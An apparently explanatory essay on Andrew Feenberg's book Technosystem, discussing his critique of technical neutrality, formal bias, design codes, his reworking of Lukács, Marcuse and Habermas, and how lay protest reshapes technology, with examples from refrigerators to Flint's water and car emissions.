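# Andrew Feenberg's Technosystem (2017): rationality and public struggle over technology

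## What is the technosystem, and why does Feenberg deny that it is neutral?

Andrew Feenberg's *Technosystem* (2017) is a work of social philosophy about the place of reason in modern institutions. It examines the reasoning people use to set prices, process applications and design machines. Feenberg thinks this reasoning has social choices built into it even when nobody makes a mistake, and that ordinary people can dispute those choices without rejecting reason.

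Feenberg studied under Herbert Marcuse, author of *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), and held the Canada Research Chair in Philosophy of Technology at Simon Fraser University until he retired. He has written that he found the theme of *Technosystem* in a maternity ward in the early 1970s. Feminist campaigners had just got partners admitted to delivery rooms, against long medical tradition, and he was among the first to benefit. The experience made him wonder how many supposedly rational rules are arbitrary.

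Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century social critics that included Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. They held that instrumental rationality, which is reasoning about the most effective means to an end without judging the end, had come to dominate modern life. In Feenberg's view, these critics saw the danger but analysed no actual technology in detail and had no convincing theory of how a public might resist. He draws that detail from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how social actors shape scientific knowledge and technical design. STS researchers produced good case studies but had little to say about why some actors have so much more power than others. Feenberg calls his combination of the two approaches critical constructivism.

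The book opens with three chapters on method, which draw on Marx, the French philosopher Michel Foucault and Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology. The next chapter applies the method to the internet. Three chapters of theory follow, on experience, what it means for a thing to have a function, and protest, and the conclusion discusses progress. In *No escape from the technosystem?*, the sociologist Simon Susen (2020) complained that only chapters 5 and 7 are new, that the rest are revised articles, and that the conclusion, which Feenberg presents as a summary, is really a separate discussion of another philosopher's book. He would have preferred a subtitle that included the words "Philosophical Essays".

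This is fair as a description. Feenberg mentions in *Critical Constructivism*, a later defence of his approach, that chapter 2 also appeared in a handbook of STS. The composition also has a drawback, since the fullest definition of the technosystem appears only on page 159 of about 210. But the argument against neutrality is mostly in the first two chapters, and whether it succeeds doesn't depend on how the rest of the book was put together.

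### Three procedures, one system

In the preface, Feenberg uses "technosystem" to mean the "field of technically rational disciplines and operations associated with markets, administrations, and technologies" (quoted in Thomas's review, *Andrew Feenberg, ‘Technosystem’*). His definition on page 159, which opens Wolff's *Towards a Critical Theory of the Technosystem* (2019), adds a purpose by describing "a field of technical practices aimed at control of the environment". The environment here includes the economy and office work as well as nature.

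Feenberg distinguishes two senses of "rational". A belief is rational if good evidence and sound reasoning support it. A procedure is rational if it follows its own well-formed rules, so an office's procedures can be rational even if its rules have no scientific basis. Feenberg does not use the word as praise, and *The Rational Critique of Rationality* gives Hitler's Germany as an example of a high degree of organisational rationality.

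Each part of the technosystem has a procedure that resembles something scientists do. In a market, people exchange equivalents, trading money for goods or labour of the same value, like the two sides of an equation. In an administration, officials apply rules to cases, much as a physicist brings an event under a law. With technologies, people optimise by measuring results and looking for the design that achieves the most for the least effort. People in every society have traded, classified one another and improved their tools. Under feudalism, though, taxation moved more goods than trade did, and tradition determined which class people belonged to. According to Feenberg, only modern societies run most of their affairs through large institutions built around these procedures, whose leaders can rewrite the rules overnight.

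A mortgage involves markets, administration and technology. The lender sells credit at a market price, sorts applicants into classes according to rules, and uses computers to calculate the risk of each loan. Feenberg treats the three as one system mainly in the sense that they depend on each other. He thinks that markets and administrations are inconceivable without a technical framework, and that they in turn govern every technology. The three also share the aim of control, and they are protected from criticism in the same way, because anyone who objects to the outcome seems to be objecting to reason.

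Technologies, markets and administrations still differ in what they need to work. A bridge stands only if its designers had true beliefs about steel, whereas a benefits office can run for decades on a rule based on no knowledge at all, as long as officials apply it consistently. This difference matters because Feenberg developed the instrumentalization theory, his account of how things acquire technical functions, with devices in mind. He says that it extends to markets and administrations "with some modifications".

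### Several designs that work

Roughly, the view Feenberg opposes is that engineers apply neutral knowledge of nature, so a well-made machine is also neutral and only its users take sides. In *Critical Constructivism*, he grants that technical decisions generally depend on evidence and efficiency, but he denies that these are enough to determine a single design.

According to the thesis of underdetermination, technical reasons alone do not settle which of several workable designs people adopt. In a 2023 interview, McCarthy and Feenberg discuss the refrigerator. Early gas and electric models seemed about equally good, and many people thought gas was better because it had some advantages. Electricity won, Feenberg says, largely because the electrical industry was more concentrated than the gas industry and had more political influence. Builders put up new suburbs without gas lines, which made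 an electric refrigerator the sensible choice for households there. An engineer who compared costs in such a suburb would have been right to favor electricity, but the calculation started from a situation that the industry's power had helped to produce.

Feenberg tells this story in a few sentences and without figures, so on its own it would not persuade an economic historian. The historian David Noble's study of automated machine tools, which Feenberg discusses in *Marxism and the Critique of Social Rationality*, is a stronger case because Noble investigated the buyers' motives. General Electric offered a system that recorded a skilled machinist's work and played it back, but found no buyers. Managers preferred to wait for digital systems that would turn engineering drawings directly into machine movements, without a machinist. Noble attributed this to hostility to craft labour rather than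 to neutral technical or economic reasons. The digital machines also needed skilled workers to run them.

The classic STS example, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle, is less clear-cut. Young sportsmen liked bicycles with a high front wheel, which were fast but unstable, while low-wheeled ones, which were slow but fairly safe, suited people who wanted to get somewhere. Manufacturers then tried air-filled tyres to reduce vibration. With these, the low bicycle proved fast as well as stable, and it took over. Feenberg calls the outcome contingent, but one could as easily call it a technical victory, since the low bicycle now did both jobs. Before the new tyres, though, which bicycle was better depended on who was using it.

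Still, Feenberg told McCarthy that "we have to qualify our relativism." He also distinguishes artefacts from natural science, where experiment and replication produce results far more compelling than any successful design.

### A fair wage and an unfair result

A choice between designs may be harmless, but Feenberg draws on Marx to show that a rational system can be unfair even when it works exactly as it should.

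Bias ordinarily means prejudice, such as believing that one race is less intelligent than another or applying rules unequally. Feenberg calls this substantive bias. Enlightenment critics fought it by showing that the beliefs behind aristocratic privilege were false, and opponents of slavery and of discrimination against women later used the same method. Formal bias is unfairness produced by the design of a system that applies its own rules correctly and equally, and it may involve no false belief that critics could expose.

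Marx's example is the wage. He adopted the view of economists of his day that goods sell, on average, at their value, which depends on the labour needed to produce them. Workers sell their capacity to work, so its value depends on the labour needed to produce the food and other necessities that keep them fit to return the next day. Suppose a day's necessities take six hours of labour to produce. A factory owner who pays a daily wage equal in value to six hours' labour is then paying the full market price and cheating nobody.

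But the owner also decides how long the working day lasts. If it lasts ten hours, the worker adds ten hours' worth of value to goods that belong to the owner. The wage is equal to six hours' worth, so the owner keeps the other four, which Marx called surplus value. The worker earns enough to live on and returns the next day on the same terms. Over the years owners grow rich while workers become no richer, even though every exchange between them was equal.

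This is why Marx rejected the slogan "property is theft", coined by his fellow socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, and objected to early union demands for a fair wage. The wage was already fair by the rules of the market. The problem was the owner's power to set the length of the working day, which the principle of equal exchange does not determine. Feenberg compares the length of the working day to an underdetermined feature of a machine, one that people could have designed differently under other social conditions.

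Feenberg calls the content of Marx's economics questionable and wants only the form of the argument. That form survives without the labour theory of value, because it needs only a rule that applies equally to everyone and one party with the power to set something that the rule does not. It leaves open whether owners might deserve their gain, perhaps for organising the work. Feenberg partially replies that owners became indispensable as organisers only after they had broken skilled work into fragments, so that workers could hardly follow the overall plan. Even so, the wage case mainly shows that the equality of the exchange is not sufficient proof that the arrangement is fair.

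Feenberg's other examples are closer to everyday experience. A culturally biased test can put one population at a disadvantage even if the people who wrote and marked it have no prejudice. He also cites redlining, the practice by which mortgage lenders and insurers marked whole districts as bad risks. Redlining is a more mixed case than he allows. A clerk could apply the map without prejudice, but if the people who drew it had race in mind, the procedure passed on a substantive bias that already existed.

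### How a choice hardens

Most people who work with a biased system never see the choice behind it being made, because it is already in the specifications. Feenberg calls a social choice that has become fixed in this way a design code (in earlier essays, a technical code). Wolff quotes his definition of it as "the stabilized intersection of social choice with technical specification". Refrigerators are again a mild example. Manufacturers base their capacity on the likely needs of a standard family, not on physics, and the standard is smaller where people shop daily on foot than where they shop weekly by car. The engineer then receives that capacity as a requirement.

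Child labour is a harsher example. Factory owners had machines built to a size that children could operate, then protested against child labour laws on the grounds that the "imperatives of technology" required small workers. The machines did require small workers, but only because someone had expected children to operate them.

A design code can also embody a choice that most people welcome. Feenberg's example is the gas that was once standard in refrigerators and turned out to damage the ozone layer. Environmentalists voiced public fear of skin cancer, governments turned the fear into regulations, and engineers turned the regulations into procedures. Students now learn such requirements as ordinary good practice, and people forget the dispute behind them. Much of a technical discipline's apparent neutrality comes from this forgetting. Its practitioners can apply standards impartially even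 if those standards were partisan when first proposed.

### From the factory to the clinic

Marx's examples come from the factory and the market. Feenberg extends the point to public institutions by using Foucault, who held that knowledge and power develop together. Criminology and psychiatry arose alongside institutions that confined people. Confinement let experts study these people and use what they learned to reshape them in new ways. Foucault's main architectural example is the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can watch every cell. Feenberg writes that the Panopticon "is its function" (quoted in Corradetti's review of *Technosystem*), so nobody can separate a neutral building from the use its owners make of it.

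If power is present in techniques of this kind, a revolution that replaces the people at the top leaves it in place. Feenberg therefore traces the bias of rational systems to "operational autonomy" rather than ownership. He uses the term for managers' freedom to make decisions without regard to the views or interests of the people they affect. He finds it in schools as well as firms. Teachers keep some say in how a school runs as long as they judge pupils' work by professional standards. Once administrators redefine education as test scores and rankings, they can direct teachers much as a business directs its staff.

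The charge of formal bias fits Foucault's cases less closely than it fits wages, because it requires a group that benefits. Marx could say who gained and where the gain came from. For Foucault, everyone both exercises power and is subject to it, so it is harder to name the group that a clinic or a welfare office favours. Feenberg can answer that these institutions favour managers, but managers gain discretion and not, at least directly, wealth. Wolff finds the link between Marx and Foucault intuitively compelling but would have liked Feenberg to say more about how Foucault's idea of power changed over time.

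### Is Feenberg a determinist?

Technological determinism combines two claims: that technology develops along a single track by its own logic, and that technology determines the shape of society. Barbin, reviewing the book in *Andrew Feenberg, Technosystem*, places Feenberg narrowly between this doctrine and complete relativism, either of which would leave people unable to contest a technology. Susen thinks Feenberg fails to avoid determinism, and finds it ironic that he criticises the doctrine and yet, in central passages, "flirts with, if not subscribes to" it. Susen's charge concerns the second claim, since underdetermination, if true, rules out the first.

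Susen's two main examples are Feenberg's claims that "[s]ocial groups exist through the technologies that bind their members together" and that progress "is realized essentially through technosystem change". Susen replies that not all groups owe their existence to technology, and that social struggles have economic, cultural and political sides as well as a technical one. He could also have cited Feenberg's announcement of the book, which describes a technical environment that "determines most of our choices and actions".

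The book argues instead that society and technology shape each other, which it calls co-production. Feenberg illustrates this with M. C. Escher's print *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands draw each other. People form groups around machines, markets and offices, and then change them from within. For example, the planners of the French computer network Minitel meant it to distribute information, but its users turned it into a way to message strangers in the hope of a date. The network brought these users together but did not determine how they used it.

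That is enough to show that Feenberg is not a determinist in the strict sense. One of Susen's two pieces of evidence is also weaker than it seems. As Susen himself explains earlier in the review, the technosystem includes markets and administrations, so Feenberg does not leave out the economy or the state when he ties progress to technosystem change. The other piece of evidence still counts against Feenberg, because there he writes of technologies alone and of social groups without qualification. A family or a religious congregation is an obvious counterexample. Co-production does not help him with these groups, because it relates technology to the groups that technology has formed and ignores whatever else holds people together. Feenberg therefore overstates his claim, though this is a less serious fault than determinism.

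Feenberg himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that capitalist and communist countries had opposed systems of ownership yet ran their factories in much the same way. A determinist can easily explain this by saying that modern industry requires control from above. Feenberg answers that Soviet planners copied machines and management methods that Western owners had developed to control labour, and so imported the control along with the equipment. This answer fits co-production and traces the similarity to a social cause. It would persuade more readers if he could point to a large industrial economy built on other designs, but he cannot, and he admits that the dream of a technology designed and controlled by its builders and users "has never been fully realized". Alternatives existed for refrigerators and machine tools, and somebody chose between them, but the alternative for industry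 as a whole is still a hypothesis.

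## How does the book rework Lukács, Marcuse and Habermas?

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that modern people reason better and better about means while losing the ability to justify ends. Earlier societies took their purposes from religion and myth. The Enlightenment discredited the myths, and science could not supply new purposes. People can use science to work out how to build a dam, but not to decide whether they should want one. Weber called the result disenchantment. Feenberg sees disenchantment in how objects look. Makers in premodern societies combined symbolic associations with sound technical insight, whereas an industrial machine has no meaning beyond its function. Efficiency, which competition forces on every firm, seems to be the only norm that survives.

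György Lukács, Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas all started from this description. Lukács blamed the economy, Marcuse blamed the kind of technical reason that capitalism produced, and Habermas blamed the spread of technical reason into areas where it does not belong. Feenberg borrows from all three and uses his own theory of how things acquire functions to try to correct what he thinks they got wrong.

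### The busy investor

Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist, set out his theory of reification in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). Reification means that social relations appear to people as things governed by laws they cannot change. Prices, for example, result from what people do, but to each buyer they seem like facts of nature. Lukács called this a "second nature". People learn its laws and use them to their own advantage, as an engineer uses the laws of physics, but their actions don't change those laws.

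Lukács called this attitude "contemplative", a confusing word, since it has little to do with sitting still. One of his examples, which Feenberg discusses in *Rethinking Reification* (2011), is an investor who tries to position himself in relation to stock market trends rather than control them. A worker who tends an automatic machine and anyone who deals with a bureaucracy are in a similar position.

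This rests on the idea of a "form of objectivity", which fixes in advance what can count as an object. Kant had argued that the mind supplies the forms, such as space, time and causality, in which we experience anything. Westerman, who reviewed *Technosystem*, traces Lukács's term to later followers of Kant, for whom science was only one such form, an abstraction from an infinitely complex reality. Lukács thought capitalist society had its own form, the commodity, in which an hour of work appears as a quantity with a price. This way of seeing work is more than an illusion, because people act on it when they buy and sell work, and the economy would stop if they didn't.

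But an hour of work is also part of a worker's life. When an employer lengthens the working day, the accounts show more hours, while the worker is exhausted and may fall ill. Lukács described this as the content of social life overflowing its form. He expected this experience to turn workers into a class that could remake society as a whole.

Feenberg keeps Lukács's gap between form and content but gives up the revolutionary class, whose failure to appear made Lukács's politics obsolete. Some passages in Lukács seem to demand that markets and offices give way to direct human relations, while others describe reification as something people repeatedly overcome but never abolish. Feenberg follows the latter because he cannot imagine a modern society without rational institutions, though it can become easier or harder for people to revise them. In place of the working class, he looks to groups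 that a technical network has brought together.

Feenberg's other change is to extend the form of objectivity from the commodity to technical function, drawing on Martin Heidegger. Heidegger held that modern technology "enframes" the world, meaning that it treats everything in advance as raw material for some planned process, so that a river counts as a supply of power and a forest as a supply of timber. According to Westerman, Feenberg uses Heidegger to explain what happens to objects under this attitude and Lukács to explain what happens to people, who come to feel that they can no more change society than gravity. Heidegger blamed science for this attitude, whereas Lukács blamed the commodity. Susen quotes Feenberg's claim that functional understanding has become "an a priori principle for the constitution of objects".

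Feenberg points out that Heidegger's enframing sometimes seems so complete that nobody could become aware of it, which would make Heidegger's own theory impossible. Lukács's distinction avoids this problem, because a form can shape everything without containing everything. Heidegger's defenders may not accept that his theory needs this correction. In *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, a response to one of Feenberg's earlier books, Thomson objected that Feenberg follows Marcuse in exaggerating Heidegger's fatalism.

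Wolff complains that Feenberg relies on Lukács without updating him. Drawing on the political theorist Anita Chari, Wolff argues that people in today's economy often look energetic and inventive rather than passive, though their experience is still fragmented. The example of the investor best answers this objection. A courier who studies a delivery app's bonuses and plans the whole day around them is as busy as the investor and, in Lukács's sense, as contemplative, because none of this activity changes the app's rules. Feenberg also does some updating himself, as in 2011, when he described government offices adopting forms of accountability modelled on markets.

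I don't think this fully answers the complaint, however. Lukács's workers resist because they feel the difference between their lives and the form imposed on them, but a freelancer who sees long hours as a personal project may not feel that difference. Feenberg also writes in *Critical Constructivism* that most modern management and technology "is designed to suppress the agency" of people and things. This description fits an assembly line much better than a platform that earns money from what its users do.

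### Efficiency and the gestalt switch

Marcuse studied under Heidegger, and in *The Politics of Meaning* (2016) Feenberg reads *One-Dimensional Man* as a synthesis of Heidegger with Lukács and others. With Horkheimer and Adorno, Marcuse held that the rational control of nature had led to some people controlling others. *Mediation is Message* presents this as a paradox, since the Enlightenment had expected domination to recede as reason advanced. Marcuse added that technical rationality justifies this domination by making anyone who objects look unreasonable. Feenberg adopts this idea directly when he calls rationality the dominant ideology and describes *Technosystem* as a new kind of ideology critique.

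In Feenberg's reconstruction of the argument against Weber in *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996), Marcuse grants that efficiency has a neutral definition, as the ratio of outputs to inputs. But nobody can calculate that ratio until somebody has decided what counts as an input, an output, a waste product or a hazard. Suppose a packing plant speeds up its line. It becomes more efficient if the only inputs are wages and electricity, but it may become less efficient if the owner also has to pay for the workers' back injuries. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Weber called capitalist management rational without qualification, and Marcuse replied that it was rational only where workers did not own their tools.

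Marcuse concluded that a free society would develop a different science and technology, which would treat nature as another subject. Feenberg explains that Marcuse meant that natural things have potentialities of their own, which designers should respect, and was not recommending "chatting with nature". Marcuse's model was art, especially that of the surrealists, who wanted to fuse reason with imagination. Feenberg admits that this sounds wildly implausible but finds some intuitive sense in it. Frank Lloyd Wright's houses, for instance, were designed to fit their surroundings in a way that Mies van der Rohe's buildings were not. Still, Feenberg thought that the hope of a transformed science had almost no audience left and discredited the rest of Marcuse's approach.

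Westerman reports that in *Technosystem* Feenberg remains unconvinced that imagination could overcome the domination Marcuse described. Feenberg calls instead for a "gestalt switch", an idea that Corradetti traces to the philosopher of technology Don Ihde. The term comes from the psychology of perception, where a drawing can look like a duck and then like a rabbit although no line has moved. Similarly, people can come to see a system that looked impartial as the product of conflicts over values. Suppose a pedestrian has always taken the timing of a crossing light as a fact of traffic engineering, and then learns that the planners counted the minutes lost by drivers but not by walkers. The pedestrian can see the light differently without any new science and ask for a new calculation in the planners' own terms, which is what Feenberg means by a switch made from within technical culture.

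Corradetti suspects that the idea lacks "dialectical drive". For Marcuse, saying what a thing is already said something about what it ought to be, so criticism arose from the thing itself. If Feenberg offers only two ways of seeing, the conflict between them stays external, and perhaps people could switch back just as easily. Lukács's overflowing content gives Feenberg a partial answer, since a polluted river goes on making people ill however they look at it. Feenberg also finds something like Marcuse's potentialities in everyday speech. When people talk about the "health" of a river, they mix fact with value, although physics and chemistry give no reason to prefer living fish to dead ones. This explains why people would want to look again, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, and seeing the crossing light differently does not change its timing.

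### Technology in its proper place

Habermas, from the next generation of the Frankfurt School, thought Marcuse's new technology was a romantic myth. His essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968) distinguishes work, in which people look for effective means to a goal, from interaction, in which they try to understand each other. He places technology under work. It extends the human body, as glasses help the eyes and a washing machine replaces the hands, so it is a "project of the human species as a whole", and no class or period could have a fundamentally different kind. He sees a problem when governments treat moral and political questions as technical ones and so remove them from public discussion.

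*The Theory of Communicative Action* (published in English in 1984 and 1987) develops this into a theory of modern society. Habermas separates the lifeworld, the everyday world of shared experience and meaning, from the system, which consists of the market economy and the administrative state. Money and power coordinate what people do in the system, so a shopper can buy bread and a tax office can collect taxes without having to persuade anyone. Habermas accepts this as a practical necessity in a large society. But he objects when money and power take over areas that depend on mutual understanding, such as family life or public debate. He calls this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

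A diagram in the book also shows where Marcuse stands in this scheme. Habermas lists three attitudes (objective, moral and expressive) that people can take towards three worlds (things, society and feelings). He thinks only some of the nine combinations can build on past achievements and so become more rational over time. He excludes a moral relation to things and an expressive relation to society. Feenberg observes that the first exclusion rules out Marcuse's respect for nature, and the second rules out the counterculture of the 1960s, in which Marcuse had placed his hopes.

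Feenberg's main objection to Habermas is that technology "drops out of the Habermasian equation" after the 1968 essay. The word does not even appear in the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. Money and power remain as the means of coordination. Leaving out technology is odd, because a conveyor belt also coordinates people without requiring their agreement. Feenberg thinks Habermas's theory could in principle accommodate a critique of technology, and he links the omission to the assumption that technology is neutral as long as it stays in its own sphere. On that assumption, people can argue about how far technology should extend, but the design of a machine inside the factory is not a political question.

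Feenberg considers how Habermas might reply. Habermas never denied that social demands influence which devices people build. He could say that these demands affect only how technical reason is applied and leave its principle pure, just as we don't reject the principle of equality because real laws apply it badly. Feenberg answers that the comparison works better for ethics than for technology. A principle of equality helps people to criticise an unequal law, but the bare definition of efficiency doesn't help them to criticise the packing plant, because it leaves open whether injuries count as an input.

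Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, finds the charge that Habermas treats technology as neutral only partly right. Believing that human beings have a permanent interest in controlling their surroundings does not commit Habermas to neutrality, because every particular device may also serve somebody's particular interests. Feenberg himself assumes a "basic technical relation" present throughout history. In Oraldi's view, Habermas went wrong by equating technology with technical rationality, which he took to be neutral. This seems to me a better diagnosis than Feenberg's, but it doesn't help Habermas much, since he makes this equation in the 1968 essay Feenberg criticised.

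Susen complains more harshly that Feenberg caricatures both Habermas and Axel Honneth, Habermas's successor in the Frankfurt tradition. He quotes Feenberg's claim in *Technosystem* that both men associate norms with a participant's viewpoint and facts about power with an observer's. Feenberg gives no textual evidence for this claim, and Susen replies that both philosophers regard the two viewpoints as intertwined. But Feenberg's sentence begins "For analytic purposes", and a philosopher can separate the viewpoints for analysis while believing that they are intertwined in practice.

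Elsewhere Feenberg reads Honneth closely. Honneth defines reification as forgetting that other people are people, and concludes that Lukács was wrong to call wage labour reified, because entering a contract involves recognising the other party. Feenberg responds that wage labour was one of Lukács's main examples, so Honneth's definition must be wrong, and he notes Honneth's own admission that reification in this sense is rare. He also borrows a point from Honneth's early work, that technical rules do not fully determine how people carry them out. Susen is right that the sentence in the book needed support, but "caricature" is too strong a word for Feenberg's treatment of Habermas and Honneth in general.

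Corradetti's doubt is harder to answer. He asks whether abandoning the division between system and lifeworld improves our ability to criticise society. With the division, it is easy to say why selling court verdicts would be wrong, since money would be deciding a question that belongs to argument. Feenberg thinks that instrumental and communicative reason mix in every institution, so he needs another standard. In 2011 he suggested judging systems politically, by how far they respect civil rights and the will of the majority. That standard gives less guidance when the majority wants to put something up for sale. However, he could keep a version of Habermas's boundary, because in 1996 he called two kinds of critique complementary: one about the limits on where technology should go, and one about how to design it once it is there.

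### From tree to board

Feenberg's alternative is the instrumentalization theory, which combines causal and cultural steps. He uses lumber as an example in *Critical Constructivism*, and an ordinary wooden board illustrates how the steps work.

First, loggers take a tree out of the forest, where it sheltered birds and held soil in place. Feenberg calls this decontextualization. The loggers then strip off the branches and bark, leaving only the properties a builder can use, such as strength and length. He calls this step reduction. Heidegger and the Frankfurt School had these operations in mind when they described technology as a kind of violence, and Feenberg agrees that the potential exists.

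To become a board, a stripped trunk has to fit a system of construction, with its standard widths and thicknesses, building laws and customers. It also has to mean something to the people who use it, who call it "lumber" and see part of a house. Feenberg describes this as giving the object a new context and a social meaning. These cultural steps guide the causal ones from the first cut, because the loggers chose the tree based on what they already knew the building trade would accept. Feenberg insists that the cultural and causal steps are aspects of one process and can be separated only in analysis.

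The theory covers the people who act as well as the material they act on. Technical action typically affects its object far more than the actor, as when a logger cuts down a tree, but the actor is never wholly unaffected. The tools and practices of carpentry make someone a carpenter, and pollution from a technical process may eventually reach the people who profit from it. As Westerman points out, Feenberg stresses that people belong to the same natural system they act on.

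The analytic philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, whom Feenberg discusses in chapter 6, had already explained an artefact's function by its physical properties together with the beliefs and aims that make up a plan for using it. According to Susen, Feenberg adds that the plan depends on a whole way of life. For example, an individual builder can intend to use a board, but cannot create the building code just by intending it.

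If Feenberg is right, Habermas's neutral core of technology is an abstraction, because every technical step has some cultural direction. Reform would also not have to wait for Marcuse's new science. For example, if a building code begins to require timber from forests that owners replant, the saws and the physics stay the same, but loggers choose different trees, so the change affects the process from its beginning.

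For years many readers thought the theory described a neutral technical stage followed by a social one, the view Feenberg was attacking, because he had called the two sides "primary" and "secondary" instrumentalization. He accepts some of the blame. His earliest versions also argued that capitalism eliminated the secondary side, which implied that the two could exist apart. He now says that capitalism replaces many traditional meanings with new ones. In *Technosystem* he renamed the two sides "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization". The new names would probably not satisfy Oraldi, who complains that Feenberg still understands the expressive side of technology through technical rationality.

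The correction also helps answer Susen's charge that Feenberg romanticises premodern life. Susen quotes Feenberg's claim that "non-functional relations" were the rule in most areas of life until late modernity, when people came to treat everything as a function. He asks how anyone could prove this, and argues that treating things as functions is part of being human. He also suspects a hidden conservatism like Heidegger's, but this suspicion is weak, because Feenberg writes that the way lies "forward to nature, not back to it", and that there is no natural condition to restore. In his theory, function is also universal, as Susen argues, since even making a plank takes a tree out of its context.

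Feenberg thinks modern societies are new in having technical disciplines that describe objects without mentioning the society around them. He compares a totem pole with a television. Both are means of communication, but only the television can be described as a complex causal mechanism without reference to its social setting. This claim is about how modern experts describe and design things, and it could be true even if premodern life was no gentler. The sentence that Susen quotes goes well beyond this claim. Feenberg would need historical evidence about most of premodern life to defend it, including the lives of serfs, whose lords may have valued them chiefly for the days of labour they owed.

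## How can lay people argue with experts, and does it work?

The instrumentalization theory holds that cultural choices guide every technical step. If so, people without technical training may have good reasons to want a different design. Chapter 7 of *Technosystem*, "The Logic of Protest", tries to explain what those reasons are and how experts could come to accept them.

Feenberg starts from what people learn by living with a technology. In the 2023 interview, McCarthy and Feenberg discuss Plato's remark in the *Republic* that the user of a craftsman's product knows it better than the maker does. Feenberg makes the somewhat weaker claim that the two kinds of knowledge are complementary. Makers have the skills of their discipline, while users and victims find out what the product does after it leaves the workshop.

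One of Feenberg's examples, in *Critical Constructivism*, is the water supply of Flint, Michigan. Residents noticed the colour and smell of their water, and a scientist helping them tested it and found lead. In the test, lead was an element with a certain atomic weight, but to the residents it was a danger to their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Similarly, "purity" is a technical term for the people who run a water system, but residents who demand pure water are also complaining that someone has wronged them.

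Susen objects that Feenberg associates experience with everyday life and forgets that scientists depend on it too. The Flint case supports Susen, since smelling the water and testing it were two parts of one investigation. But the objection only slightly weakens Feenberg's argument, because if experts and lay people learn in similar ways, they should find it easier to understand each other.

### From one injury to a general rule

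An official who rejects an application because it arrived late applies a known rule to a case. Kant called this determinant judgement. Reflective judgement starts from a particular case and seeks a general rule for it. In Kant's example, people who call a rose beautiful cannot prove it from a rule, yet they expect others to agree, so they have to consider how the rose would look to someone else. Kant called this an enlarged mentality.

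The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that people also judge this way in politics, and Feenberg extends the idea to technology. Suppose a wheelchair user cannot get over a kerb. At first this may look like private bad luck. The wheelchair user then argues that the kerb is one example of a general fault in streets, which engineers have designed only for people who can walk. If others come to agree, they have found a new rule for building streets and have what Feenberg calls an "enlarged technical mentality".

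Barbin asks whether reflective judgement can account for the objective side of technical problems, since materials limit what anyone can build, but thinks Feenberg's theory of function resolves this difficulty because it treats physical and social factors as interacting from the start. A simpler answer is that reflective judgement can identify the kerb as a problem, and engineers can then test which slope of ramp is safe. Unlike Kant's lover of roses, protesters can often support their judgement with a measurement.

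But many injuries never become public issues. To explain why, Feenberg uses the work of Albena Azmanova, a political theorist who distinguishes four levels in the normative structure of a society: the rules of its institutions, people's various values and interests, principles of justice, and a shared sense of which concerns are relevant. She calls this shared sense "phronetic", from the Greek for practical wisdom. Without it, opponents in a debate could not agree on what they were disagreeing about. As Wolff explains, they learn it through social practices, and a grievance that doesn't fit it may go unheard.

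This seems to favour the existing order. Feenberg emphasises the opposite possibility in his contribution to *Emancipation, Progress, Critique* (Azmanova, Saar and colleagues, 2018). When a practice causes enough suffering, people can challenge it using the categories that the practice itself made relevant. For example, if a hospital justifies all its rules by patient safety, patients can use that standard to challenge the rules. If such challenges succeed, more kinds of complaint will count as relevant next time.

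### Arguing on the experts' ground

Feenberg thinks rhetoric describes these disputes better than Habermas's ideal of a rational consensus. He does not mean empty persuasion. Ancient teachers of rhetoric listed standard starting points for an argument, and Feenberg offers a similar list for arguments about technology, based on the operations in his instrumentalization theory.

Decontextualization means treating a thing apart from its surroundings, as loggers do when they take a tree out of the forest. An engineer does the same to a river by treating it as a supply of cooling water. Anglers who object that the warm discharge is killing fish are putting the river back into its surroundings. They can do this with ordinary reasoning, because everyone picks out some features of a thing and ignores others, and engineers do the same more precisely. Feenberg can therefore describe rationality as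 "distributed across the lines dividing expert from lay" (quoted by Wolff).

Words that both sides use, such as "health" and "security", help a complaint reach the experts. Protesters express a technical matter in everyday language, and experts translate the demand into a specification. Feenberg regards a protest as half of a dialogue, which an expert completes by responding.

Feenberg draws on the French theorist Michel de Certeau to describe the inequality between institutions and their subordinates. Institutions have strategies, which are official plans they can carry out from a secure position, while subordinates have only tactics, which are unofficial moves in a space someone else controls. For example, a water company can publish a five-year plan, and its customers can bring bottles of brown water to a public meeting. Voting seldom helps the customers, because technical questions rarely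 decide elections and constituency boundaries seldom match those of a pipe network. People on the same network may not think of themselves as a group until a scandal or breakdown brings them together.

### The cleaner car

Feenberg's standard for a successful protest comes from Simondon's idea of concretization, in which one structure comes to serve several functions. Simondon called a design "abstract" if each function has its own structure. Feenberg's article *Simondon and constructivism* (2015) uses the example of the air-cooled engine. A water-cooled engine needs a radiator and pump to carry heat away, while the case of an air-cooled engine both contains the combustion and gets rid of the heat. Nearly all carmakers now use water cooling, so engineers evidently don't always prefer the more integrated design.

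Feenberg extends Simondon's work on how the parts of a machine fit together by adding the people who make demands on it. He counts a redesign as technical progress if it meets a new demand without losing any existing function, because the machine then does more than before. It is also moral progress if the demand came from people whom the old design had harmed. The electric car, for instance, combines the demands of commuters and environmentalists. Feenberg uses such cases to argue that environmental requirements need not sacrifice efficiency to ideology. Westerman notes that these redesigns also create alliances between groups that wanted different things from the same object.

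The history of car pollution shows the whole process. In Feenberg's account, city residents demanded cleaner air, and the car industry refused until legislation forced it to comply. Engineers then learned to build cleaner cars, and their textbooks now include the requirement. The public no longer has to argue with the industry about it, and people forget the protest, as they forgot the one over refrigerator gas. Feenberg calls this forgetting a "technological unconscious".

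The historian Ann Johnson gives details in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that fit the theory better than Feenberg's own summary does. Carmakers had treated emissions as a problem of capturing harmful gases from the exhaust. Under the standards of the 1970s, they began to reconsider combustion and ask whether they could combine better combustion with capture. In Simondon's terms, a device that only captures gases is an abstract addition, while a cleaner-burning engine is closer to a concretization.

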